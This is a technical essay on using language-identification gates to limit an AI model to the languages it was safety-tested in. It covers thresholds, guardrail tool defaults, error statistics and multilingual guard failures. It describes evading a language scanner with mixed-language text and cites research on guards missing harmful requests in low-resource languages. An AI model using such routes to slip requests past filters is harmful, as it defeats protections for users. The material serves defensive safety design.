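A gate shouldn't copy the thresholds in *FineWeb2*, which recommends a lower threshold for a language with a close relative. The identifier is less confident about such a language, so a high threshold would discard too much good text. But at a gate that refuses undecided messages, a lower threshold for Spanish would admit more of the Catalan and Galician messages that the identifier mislabels as Spanish with moderate confidence.

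A gate also needs a different probability. Chow's rule asks whether the label is right, but the gate only needs to know whether the message is in scope. Let q be the probability that it is, A the cost of a wrong admission and B the cost of a wrong refusal. Admitting has an expected cost of (1 − q)A and refusing has one of qB, so the gate should admit when

q > A / (A + B)

If a wrong admission is as bad as four wrong refusals, the gate should admit an input when q, the probability that its language is in scope, is above 0.8. The developer can estimate q by adding up the probabilities of all the labels in scope. Suppose only Spanish and English are in scope, and the identifier gives the one-word message "No" probabilities of 0.45 for Spanish, 0.40 for English and 0.15 for Italian. No single label reaches the usual threshold of 0.5, so a gate that uses that threshold can't decide. A gate that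 uses the sum would admit the message, because Spanish and English add up to 0.85. Using the sum takes no extra computation, but it is no better calibrated than the individual probabilities.

### Refusing or admitting undecided messages

A confidence threshold adds a third result, "undecided", to the identifier's output, but the gate must still either admit or refuse each undecided message. Raising the threshold makes the gate stricter if it refuses these messages and more permissive if it admits them.

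Suppose the pharmacy again receives 970,000 messages in scope and 30,000 outside it. The next table sorts the messages by confidence, using invented figures.

| Message | Label | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.9 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | In scope | 20,600 | 80,000 | 850,000 |
| In scope | Outside | 11,400 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Outside | In scope | 1,400 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Outside | Outside | 4,000 | 8,000 | 15,000 |

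The gate's errors then depend on the default:

| Threshold | Wrong admissions, undecided refused | Wrong refusals, undecided refused | Wrong admissions, undecided admitted | Wrong refusals, undecided admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 19,400 | 3,000 | 19,400 |
| 0.5 | 1,600 | 40,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.9 | 600 | 120,000 | 15,000 | 2,000 |

If the gate refuses undecided messages, a threshold of 0.5 stops 1,400 of the wrong admissions. If it admits them, wrong admissions more than double. Those 1,400 still get in, and so do 4,000 messages that the gate used to refuse correctly because their labels were outside the scope.

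A gate that admits undecided messages refuses only those confidently labelled as outside the scope, and a higher threshold leaves fewer of these. Raising the threshold can therefore never reduce wrong admissions, whatever figures replace the invented ones. A developer who raises it for safety, without checking how the gate handles undecided messages by default, may cause the gate to admit more messages.

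There is still a case for admitting undecided messages, because most of them are in scope. At a threshold of 0.5, 32,000 of the 37,400 undecided messages are in scope, so refusing them all turns away about six covered customers for each out-of-scope message it keeps out. The pharmacy could soften this by asking customers to rewrite the question as a full sentence in English, Spanish or Hindi, and then running the identifier on the new message. That is still a refusal, but many customers would get their answer on the second attempt.

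The best threshold also depends on the share of messages that are outside the scope. *Robust Open-Set Spoken Language Identification and the CU MultiLang Dataset* (2023) reports an accuracy on speech recordings of 34% with a threshold of 0, 70% at 0.81 and 46% at 1. At 1 the system treats every recording as being in an unlisted language, so about 46% of the test recordings must have been in one. At the pharmacy, only 3% of messages are outside the scope, so treating every message that way would be right only 3% of the time. A threshold chosen for accuracy on such a test would therefore probably be too high for the pharmacy. Accuracy also counts both kinds of error equally, and there is no reason to do that in a safety case.

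### What ready-made tools do

Several guardrail products include a language check, and their documentation shows which default each one uses.

LLM Guard, the open-source package that contains Protect AI's *Language Scanner*, lets undecided messages through. If no language reaches the threshold, the scanner returns "valid" and a risk score of 0, the same as for a message with no detected risk. The documentation gives the number of supported languages as 22 but lists only 20, and Catalan, Galician and Marathi are not among them. With this scanner, a Catalan message to the pharmacy would pass if the identifier labelled it Spanish or if no label reached the threshold. The scanner would block the message only if the identifier confidently gave it a label such as Italian or French.

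This default is especially weak against deliberate attacks, which Protect AI gives as a reason for using the scanner. An attacker can get through with text that the identifier can't classify confidently, even if it doesn't look like a covered language. For example, a message could mix several languages so that none of them reaches the threshold.

The scanner is also getting old. Protect AI's *Changelog* dates the scanner's switch to its current identification model to November 2023 and lists no release after May 2025. Ben, who writes for a competing vendor, Grepture, reports in *LLM Guard Is Archived* that the project's code has been read-only since July 9, 2026. Developers can still install the package, but they would have to fix any faults themselves.

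The identifier in F5's AI Gateway supports the same 20 languages. F5's *Language Identification* gives a default threshold of 0.5, below which the result becomes "unknown" with a confidence of 0.0. The result can also be "unknown" when the threshold is switched off. The gateway refuses messages by language only if the developer turns that function on, and it then requires every language it detects in a message to be on the allowed list. The documentation doesn't specify whether "unknown" counts as a language missing from the list, so a developer would have to test it. The answer matters most for short messages, since F5 reports about 76% accuracy for texts of one to five tokens (words or parts of words).

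Mastra's *LanguageDetector* uses a language model as the identifier. When it detects another language, the developer can have it record the result, log a warning and let the message through, translate the message, or block it. If the language model fails to respond, the "warn" setting treats the message as being in a covered language, while "strict" blocks it. However, the detector requires a minimum text length and acts only when the confidence exceeds the threshold, so short or undecided messages seem to pass even with "block" and "strict".

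NeuralTrust offers a validator that uses Google Translate to detect the language. The request goes through if detection fails, and also if the language is wrong, though in that case the validator adds an instruction to respond in the desired language. This may keep the answers in English, but it doesn't block inputs in untested languages. Guardrails AI's *Correct Language* (2024) checks the model's answers rather than the user's messages, and by default takes no action when a check fails.

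| Tool | Undecided message | Confident label outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Valid | Not valid |
| F5 | "Unknown", with the effect on refusal unspecified | Refused if the developer turns refusal on |
| Mastra | Apparently passes | Developer chooses: record, warn, translate or block |
| NeuralTrust | Passes if detection fails | Passes with an added note |

These defaults make sense for products meant mainly to keep a conversation in one language, where an occasional foreign message does little harm. A developer who uses such a product as a safety gate has to change the default or, if that isn't possible, write extra code that refuses undecided messages.

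The safety filters of large cloud providers also depend on the language. AWS warns in *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* that its guardrails are ineffective in unsupported languages, and strongly recommends testing them in the languages a developer intends to use. According to AWS's *GuardrailTopicsTierConfig*, the Classic tier of its filter on forbidden topics supports only English, French and Spanish, so the pharmacy would need the Standard tier to have any chance of covering Hindi. If the gate admits an undecided message in an unsupported language, the developer can't count on such a filter to catch what the gate missed.

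### Requiring two identifiers to agree

The developer could run two identifiers and treat a message as undecided when they disagree. Fedorova and colleagues tried this with OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID, and it gave the lowest false positive rates on all three of their general benchmarks. They used the method to build HPLT 4.0, the next version of their web corpus.

Requiring both identifiers to agree loses little recall when both already recognize a language well. On a test of Scandinavian languages, it cut the false positive rate for Swedish from 0.8% with OpenLID-v3 to 0.3%, and recall stayed at 96.8%. The losses were much greater with harder languages. On the parliamentary debates, the false positive rate for Bosnian fell from 22% with OpenLID-v3 and 26% with GlotLID to 14%, but recall fell to 35%. On the small languages of Italy, requiring agreement removed 45% of the Venetian samples.

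The Bosnian figures also show that the two identifiers tend to make the same mistakes. They both labelled the same Croatian or Serbian sentence as Bosnian more than twice as often as the roughly 6% (0.22 × 0.26) expected if their errors were independent. Both identifiers use fastText, and Fedorova and colleagues took some of OpenLID-v3's training text from GlotLID's collection. A second identifier with a different method and different training data would probably add more protection.

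Fedorova and colleagues report that the two identifiers never agreed on the Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter users, so a gate that required agreement would have refused everyone. But their recall figures contradict this if both identifiers ran on the same users. OpenLID-v3 labelled 12 of the 22 Croatian users correctly and GlotLID 17, so both must have been right about at least seven of them. The reported lack of agreement may come from a fault in matching the labels. The result is still a good reason to test a combination of identifiers on each group of languages before relying on it.

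The pharmacy's gate could use a milder rule that admits a message when both labels are in scope, even if they differ. For example, it could admit "No" when one identifier labels it English and the other Spanish. If each identifier alone would refuse 2% of the covered messages, the two together would refuse between 2% and 4%, or up to 19,400 more customer messages per million than either would alone.

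### Labels for text that isn't language

OpenLID-v3's label for program code and other non-language text can also stop a gate from admitting some text in languages it does not cover. OpenLID-v3 labelled fewer Venetian samples as Italian than GlotLID did, and more as non-language. A gate that covered Italian but not Venetian would correctly refuse the samples labelled non-language.

Refusing inputs labelled as non-language hurts people who write informally. In the parliamentary debates, ungrammatical or very colloquial sentences often got this label, especially if they contained no distinctive words. Among the inspected Croatian sentences that got a label outside the three languages, 64% were of this kind. A customer who types "hi q ibuprofen w amoxi ok??" could easily get the non-language label too. Some legitimate messages contain no language at all. If the assistant asks about the dose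 and the customer answers "500 mg", the label is accurate, but refusing the answer would be pointless.

The gate should therefore treat an input labelled as non-language as undecided. It could refuse long blocks of code outright and use the conversation to decide how to handle a dose.

### Checking the script first

The script check described earlier can settle some undecided messages, but only by refusing them, since it can't confirm that a message in Latin letters or Devanagari is in scope. A developer could make the check stricter by listing the letters of each alphabet. *Are you speaking my languages?* does this to find errors in speech transcripts. For German, it accepts the letters a to z, the three vowels with umlauts and "ß", and ignores digits and basic punctuation. Correct transcripts almost never broke the rule, except in words such as "jalapeño" and "Beyoncé". With an alphabet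 check for Spanish and English, the pharmacy could catch Portuguese messages that contain "ã", but not "Posso tomar ibuprofeno com este antibiótico?" or the Catalan "estic embarassada", which use only letters found in Spanish. The check would also flag a Spanish message that contained a Portuguese surname such as "Magalhães", so a single unexpected letter is better treated as a reason for a closer look than for refusal.

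### Using earlier messages

A gate can use conversation history to decide on messages that contain too little evidence on their own. *Language Identification With Confidence Limits* describes an early identifier that adds up evidence word by word, keeps a range of uncertainty around the total and compares it with a threshold. A gate could keep adding up evidence across messages. Suppose 98% of customers who have been writing in Spanish write their next message in a covered language. If the next message is "No", which fits Spanish and Italian equally well, the word adds almost no evidence, and the probability that the message is in a covered language stays at about 98%.

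This would admit many of the short replies that a strict threshold rejects. But it can't help with a customer's first message, and it makes the gate slower to detect a change of language. If someone wrote two clear sentences in Spanish and then switched to Catalan, the history would make the gate more likely to admit the Catalan message.

*Are you speaking my languages?* found that telling a speech recognition model to expect the wrong language can make its output worse. With one way of stating the expected language, 1.7% of one-word English recordings produced text in an unexpected script when the expectation was correct, and 22.5% did when it was wrong. With a softer wording that allowed for other languages, the figures were 2.3% when the expectation was correct and 2.0% when it was wrong. The paper also notes that a user's language settings can mislead, because someone with only English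 in the settings may switch to Hindi mid-conversation.

Some products let developers specify the expected language instead of detecting it. Google Cloud's *MultiLanguageDetectionMetadata* describes such a setting for Model Armor, a filter for prompts. When the developer states the source language, the filter relies on that alone. If the pharmacy filled in this setting from customers' profiles, the filter would treat a Hindi message from a customer registered as an English speaker as English. It would be safer to use the customer's language history only for undecided messages, and to refuse any message confidently labeled as a language outside the scope, whatever language the customer used before.

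## Whether passing the gate puts an input inside the evidence

Once the developer has decided how the gate treats undecided messages, the gate admits a definite set of messages, and the safety case has to claim something about them. For the pharmacy, the argument could run as follows:

1. The safety evidence holds for messages in English, Spanish and Hindi.
2. The gate admits messages in other languages only at a known, small rate.
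3. That rate, which the developer measured on test messages, also holds in use.
4. So the evidence covers the messages that the assistant answers, apart from a small remainder that the safety case states.

This argument is better than the claim that every admitted message is in a tested language, which can't be true of any identifier discussed so far. It allows for the gate's mistakes and includes an estimate of them. But each premise can be false even if the identifier works exactly as its publisher describes.

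### Correct labels that cover more than the tests did

A message can have the right label and still be outside the evidence. OpenLID-v3 replaced separate labels for eight Arabic dialects with a single Arabic label. Fedorova and colleagues also merged Iranian Persian with Dari, the Persian of Afghanistan, and Bambara with Dyula, a West African language that Bambara speakers can understand. With fewer distinctions to make, the identifier makes fewer errors. But suppose a developer tests an assistant only in Egyptian Arabic and declares Arabic as its scope. A message in another Arabic dialect now gets a correct label, so the gate's measured error rate doesn't count it as an error, even though the developer never tested the assistant in that dialect.

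The pharmacy could have the same problem with Hindi if its developer tested the assistant only in Devanagari. In the earlier example with 830 romanized Hindi messages, the identifier that Benton and colleagues trained on varied spellings would recognize about 270 more messages than IndicLID, so the gate would admit that many more messages in a script the developer had not tested.

Results in Devanagari may not carry over to Latin letters. People who build web corpora often discard text that an identifier labels with low confidence, and Benton and colleagues point out that large corpora therefore contain little romanized text in Indian languages. Models trained on those corpora have had less chance to learn from such text, which would fit Khullar and colleagues' finding that language models handle romanized health messages less well.

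Developers' published test results don't always show which varieties of a language were tested. In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a document that reports a model's safety tests, for Claude Fable 5.1. One test used single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. In Anthropic's chat product, 99.53% of the model's responses did not facilitate the harm. The description of the test doesn't specify the dialect of the Arabic requests or the script of the Hindi ones, and the result combines all seven languages. The combined figure can't rule out the extreme case in which all the failures came from one language. If each language had the same number of requests, that language's failure rate would be 3.3%.

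xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) also names the languages of its refusal test, which are English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. If the pharmacy built its assistant on either of these models, the test would cover only part of its scope, because Anthropic's has no Spanish and xAI's has no Hindi.

A developer can answer this objection by declaring a narrower scope. A script check can enforce "Hindi in Devanagari", for example, but it would turn away 83% of the Hindi messages at the maternal health organization described earlier. Alternatively, the developer can test each dialect and script that the label includes and show that the results are similar. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) is a brief from an industry body of AI developers about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber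 risks. It recommends reporting results by language, dialect or script instead of as a single score.

The grading also needs to be checked in each language. Developers, including xAI, often use another language model to judge whether an answer was harmful. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute found that such models' judgments differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. If the grading model fails to flag harmful answers in Hindi, the developer will underestimate the failure rate for Hindi, and improving the gate won't correct that estimate.

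### From test messages to real ones

In the earlier example, 0.31% of the messages the pharmacy's gate admitted were outside the scope. This figure depends on which languages the customers use, how long their messages are and how informally they write. Even in the languages with the most data, GlotLID did much worse on tweets than on professional translations.

The rate of wrong admission can also differ greatly between two tests of the same languages. In Fedorova and colleagues' tests of Bosnian and Serbian, a gate that used OpenLID-v3 to accept only Croatian would wrongly admit 2.6% of Twitter users and 13% of sentences from parliament. The Twitter test combines many posts by the same user, so the identifier has much more text to classify. A developer who relied on the Twitter result would expect only a fifth of the wrong admissions that occur with single sentences.

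The figure of 2.6% also comes from only about three errors among 115 users. Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty, even when the gate makes no errors at all. Suppose the true rate of wrong admission is p and the developer tests n messages that the gate should refuse. If the errors are independent, the probability that the gate correctly refuses every message is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 300, this is about 0.05. A gate with an error rate of 1% would therefore get through the test without an error about 5% of the time. A developer who sees no errors in 300 messages can claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. This is called the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3/n. If the gate does make errors in the test, the limit is higher:

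| Errors in 300 messages | Observed rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

The limit applies only to the population the sample came from. A test on 300 Catalan sentences from Wikipedia supports a claim about Catalan on Wikipedia, which is a poor guide to Catalan typed on a phone. If the 300 messages are spread evenly over ten languages, each language has only 30, and finding no errors in 30 is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. To support a rate below 1% in each of the ten languages, the developer would need 3,000 messages in total. Messages from one customer also provide less evidence than the same number from different customers, because they tend to share vocabulary and spelling habits.

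The same arithmetic applies to the safety tests. To support a claim of a failure rate below 0.1% in each of the three languages, the developer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure in each language. Public test sets are usually too small for this. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used MultiJail, which has 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages. A perfect score in one of those languages would support a claim of a failure rate below about 1%.

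Average rates are also uninformative about users who choose their language to avoid a filter.

For ordinary customers, the best reply to these objections is to measure the out-of-scope share in use. The developer can randomly sample messages the gate has admitted and ask people who know the languages to check them. This doesn't require listing the untested languages or assuming that test messages resemble real ones. If the true share is 0.31%, a sample of 3,000 would contain about nine out-of-scope messages, which would support an upper limit of about 0.5%.

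This method requires reviewers who can tell Galician from Spanish in a five-word message, and it raises privacy concerns because they would read customers' medical questions. The result applies only to the period the sample covers, so the developer has to draw a new sample if the pharmacy opens a new branch or updates its identifier.

### How much the remainder can add

Even a good estimate of the out-of-scope share doesn't show how much harm it could do. That also depends on how often the assistant fails on those messages. The overall failure rate among admitted messages is

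(1 − q)f + qu

Here q is the share of admitted messages that are outside the scope, f is the failure rate on messages in the tested languages, and u is the failure rate on the wrongly admitted messages. If q is 0.31%, f is 0.1% and u is 5%, the overall failure rate is 0.12%. If the assistant failed on every wrongly admitted message (u = 100%), the overall rate would be 0.41%.

With the second figure, the developer can claim in the safety case that the assistant fails on fewer than 0.5% of messages without any evidence about the untested languages. For a claim of less than 0.2%, u would have to be below about 32%, and for a claim of less than 0.11%, below about 3%.

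The remainder matters more when the assistant is very safe in the tested languages. If f is 0.001% instead of 0.1%, a u of 5% raises the overall failure rate to about 0.017%, more than 16 times the rate in the tested languages, and the gate's errors cause nearly all of the failures. A gate that is good enough for a pharmacy's question service could be inadequate for a system that must be shown to avoid extremely rare disasters.

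A u of 100% is very pessimistic for the pharmacy, because most customers ask harmless questions that the assistant may well answer correctly in any language. Published tests of safeguards usually measure the share of *harmful* requests that a safeguard misses. To get the contribution to u, the developer has to multiply this by the share of wrongly admitted messages that are harmful requests. If 1% of wrongly admitted messages are harmful requests and the safeguard misses half of them, they contribute 0.5% to u. Bad medical advice in reply to innocent questions would also add to u, but a test of harmful requests doesn't measure it.

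The overall rate also doesn't show who is affected. If u is 5% and f is 0.1%, a customer whose Galician question passes the gate is 50 times as likely to get an unsafe answer as one who asks in Spanish.

### Whether safeguards fail where the gate does

The value of u depends on which messages the gate wrongly admits. Identifiers often mistake a language for a close relative, and a filter that works in Spanish may work nearly as well in Galician. But they sometimes label a distant language as English, as langid.py did with Shona and Southern Sotho, two languages of southern Africa. A filter that works in English may be of little use there.

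Some of the evidence comes from guard models, which classify requests and answers as harmful or harmless. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, translated a set of harmful requests into 100 languages and used a multilingual transformer to compute an average vector for each language. They sorted the languages into eight groups with similar vectors and trained a guard on one or two widely used languages from each group, 13 in total. They report that the guard generalizes well to other languages. The 11 languages they tested outside the training set included Galician, which is related to Spanish, and Marathi, which is related to Hindi.

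This supports the idea that a safeguard can carry over to a closely related language. However, both the training data and the tests in other languages were machine translations. As with machine-romanized text, a guard may do better on such tests than on messages that people write. Bansal and Mishra note that distant languages with little data usually benefit less from such transfer.

A guard can work considerably better in one language than in another, even when the two share a family and script. *IndicGuard* (2026) tests a guard for Indian languages on several languages that were not in its training data. The guard's average F1 on users' messages ranged from 0.75 for Konkani to 0.84 for Nepali. Both languages are related to Hindi and commonly written in Devanagari.

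Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, which tested Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 on requests to write articles about false claims. The requests were the same in all eight languages, and the guard should have flagged all of them as unsafe.

| Language | Share of requests flagged |
|---|---|
| Urdu | 50.3% |
| Arabic | 46.7% |
| English | 42.6% |
| Nepali | 42.2% |
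| French | 37.8% |
| Turkish | 33.8% |
| Farsi | 31.9% |
| Igbo | 9.1% |

The figures are low partly because many false claims don't fit the guard's categories of harm. That affects every language, so it doesn't explain why the guard missed 91% of the requests in Igbo, a Nigerian language, but 57% in English. If an identifier labelled an Igbo message as English, this guard would be much less likely to catch it than a real English one. Labelling an Urdu message as English would not have the same effect, because the guard did better in Urdu than in English.

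The assistant's own model can partly make up for a weak guard. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o complied with such requests less often in Igbo than in other languages. They suggest that it may refuse more readily in languages it handles poorly. The developer has to measure u for the whole system, because the guard and the model behind it can be weak in different languages.

*UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, reports that every family of guard models it tested scored highest in English. It warns that English scores overstate how well the guards work in low-resource languages.

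The language of a request can affect a guard even when the harmful part of the input is in English. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested guards that approve or block the actions of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or banking software. They translated only the user's request in 1,220 labelled steps, so any change in verdict came from the language of the request or from random variation, which they measured separately. The share of unsafe actions caught by Nemotron Nano 9B, a small open model, was 7.4 percentage points lower when the request was in Amharic, an Ethiopian language, than when it was in English. The share was 4.5 points lower in French and 3.7 points lower in Swahili, although French is much closer to English.

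Larger open models had the opposite problem. Nemotron 3.5, with 30 billion parameters, blocked 5.0 percentage points more safe actions when requests were in Amharic, but missed no more unsafe ones. The most capable models changed by about one point at most. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested only one of these, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in Swahili and Amharic, and it gave the same verdicts when they removed the request. Its stability may therefore show only that it did not use the request. The actions themselves also stayed in English.

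### When English is the weaker language

Zhang and colleagues found many cases in which u is not higher than f. They tested 61 combinations of language model and settings, running each request ten times. The GPT models often had their highest rate of unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 of the 61 combinations had theirs in English. The Grok models answered 22.0% of the English requests unsafely and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. The models' failure to understand some requests explains little of this, since correcting for it changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

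The pattern is concentrated in certain model families. All 16 Grok configurations and all four DeepSeek configurations did worst in English, but only two of the five Claude configurations did. In a second set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, this time including more GPT models. For an assistant built on such a model, u could be lower than f, and wrong admissions would then slightly reduce the overall failure rate. The developer therefore can't infer u just from how much data a language has, and the wrongly admitted messages would still be outside the tested scope.

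Zhang and colleagues separate the possible causes with a method from educational testing. The probability that a model gives a safe answer to a request in a given language is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. In the first bracket, θ is the model's general robustness and δ is how much that robustness changes in the language. In the second, β is how hard the request is in English, γ is how much harder requests in the language are in general, and τ is the extra difficulty of this particular request in this language. The factor α controls how strongly the difference between the brackets affects the probability.

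With invented values of α = 1, θ = 3 and zero for the rest, the model answers the English request safely 95% of the time. If another language adds a γ of 0.5, this falls to 92%. A request that also has a τ of 1.5 gets a safe answer only 73% of the time. The two requests are equally hard in English, so the developer couldn't have predicted the difference from English tests. Zhang and colleagues found that requests with a high τ were often about physical harm, such as theft and weapons. A test on general harmful requests in Portuguese might therefore miss a weakness that affects only questions about medicines.

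Still, results in tested languages carry some information about untested ones. When Zhang and colleagues left a whole language out of the data, their model still ranked a safe answer as more likely to be safe than an unsafe one 87.5% of the time, compared with 94.0% when all the languages were included (guessing would give 50%). A developer could use such a model to decide which requests to test first in a new language. But a ranking doesn't give the failure rate, so it can't replace measuring u.

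The developer also needs the failure rate for the messages that pass the gate, which may differ from the rate for all messages in their languages. A Galician message that passes as Spanish probably shares many words with Spanish, so a Spanish filter may handle it better than the average Galician message. In a message that mixes languages, however, the gate may miss the part that the filter can't handle.

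A few messages in distant languages can also account for most of the average. Suppose 2,700 of the pharmacy's 3,000 wrong admissions are in close relatives of the tested languages, with a failure rate of 0.2%, and the other 300 are in distant languages, with a rate of 5%. The average u is only 0.68%, but the 300 messages cause about three quarters of the failures. To reduce u, a developer would do better to look for messages in distant languages that the identifier labels as English than to improve how well it separates Spanish from Galician.

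### The gate as enforcement, as one layer or as a substitute for testing

A developer could treat the gate as sufficient to enforce the declared scope. The rules for automated driving are a precedent, since they also let the manufacturer set the limits. For a language gate, this is defensible if the developer has measured q on real messages and the safety case still succeeds with u at 100%. The pharmacy could then defend a claimed failure rate of 0.5% without testing another language, but many developers will need a stricter claim. Protect AI's documentation comes fairly close to this view of the gate. It recommends the company's scanner against attacks in other languages, which is a weaker claim than calling it sufficient.

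The gate can also be one layer among several, with a measured remainder that the other layers have to deal with. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, argue for using layers in general, because some harmful answers come from requests that look acceptable. Their guard checks an answer while the assistant is writing it, so the application can stop the answer partway through. At the pharmacy, such a check could catch an unsafe answer to a question that the gate should have refused, provided that the guard works in the language of the answer. (They offer one version for English and another for 17 languages.)

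Layers help most when they fail on different messages. Suppose the gate admits 10% of the harmful requests in an untested language, and the output guard misses 10% of the harmful answers. If the errors are independent, 1% of the requests get past both. But if the guard misses 60% of the harmful answers to the requests that the gate admits, 6% get past both. The developer has to test the layers together to find such overlaps. Lenin and colleagues do this with weekly attacks on their own guards, and they attribute each successful attack to the layer that should have stopped it. The pharmacy's developer could likewise record which unsafe answers came from requests that the gate should have rejected.

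Others would focus on making the safeguards work in more languages. Bansal and Mishra conclude that guards for specific languages are too limited and that developers should build universal ones. The Frontier Model Forum calls for wider testing of severe risks but doesn't expect full tests in all of the world's more than 7,000 languages. It proposes full testing for a set of high-priority languages, basic testing for others and a minimum level of safety for low-resource ones.

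The case for wider testing is strong because a gate can't make the assistant safer for the people it refuses, and it doesn't show how the assistant would treat messages the gate wrongly admits. The gate also checks only the customer's message. If the assistant reads a leaflet or web page in an untested language, that text bypasses the gate. The Frontier Model Forum lists harmful instructions in such documents among the risks that screening designed for English can miss.

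Testing in many languages is already practical, at least for general safety. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers 18 languages, including English, Spanish, Hindi and Portuguese, but not Catalan or Galician. Tests for specialized risks are harder to extend because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, they need people with both native fluency and expert knowledge. The Forum also warns that translated English tests can miss harms that have no English equivalent. A pharmacy testing in Portuguese would similarly need pharmacists who speak the language, not just a translation of its English questions.

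The formula for the overall failure rate allows a rough comparison. Suppose the pharmacy again receives 1,000,000 messages, and additional testing brings into scope the languages of 20,000 of the 30,000 out-of-scope messages. Assume f is 0.1% in the new languages too, and the gate's error rates stay the same.

| Approach | Overall failure rate if u is 5% | Overall failure rate if u is 100% | Messages refused |
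|---|---|---|---|
| Three languages, no gate | 0.25% | 3.1% | 0 |
| Three languages, with gate | 0.12% | 0.41% | 46,400 |
| More languages, no gate | 0.15% | 1.1% | 0 |
| More languages, with gate | 0.11% | 0.20% | 28,800 |

If u is 5%, testing more languages without a gate is almost as safe as keeping the gate and the three original languages, and it turns nobody away. If the developer doesn't know u and has to assume the worst, the gate makes a much bigger difference. The choice therefore depends on u, which the developer can find out only by testing the assistant in languages outside the scope.

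The developer doesn't have to test all these languages at once. The labels of refused messages can help show which languages customers use most, although in the earlier example 42% of those messages were really in English, Spanish or Hindi. If speakers checked a sample and found that most of the remaining messages were in Portuguese, the developer could test that language next and then let the gate admit it.
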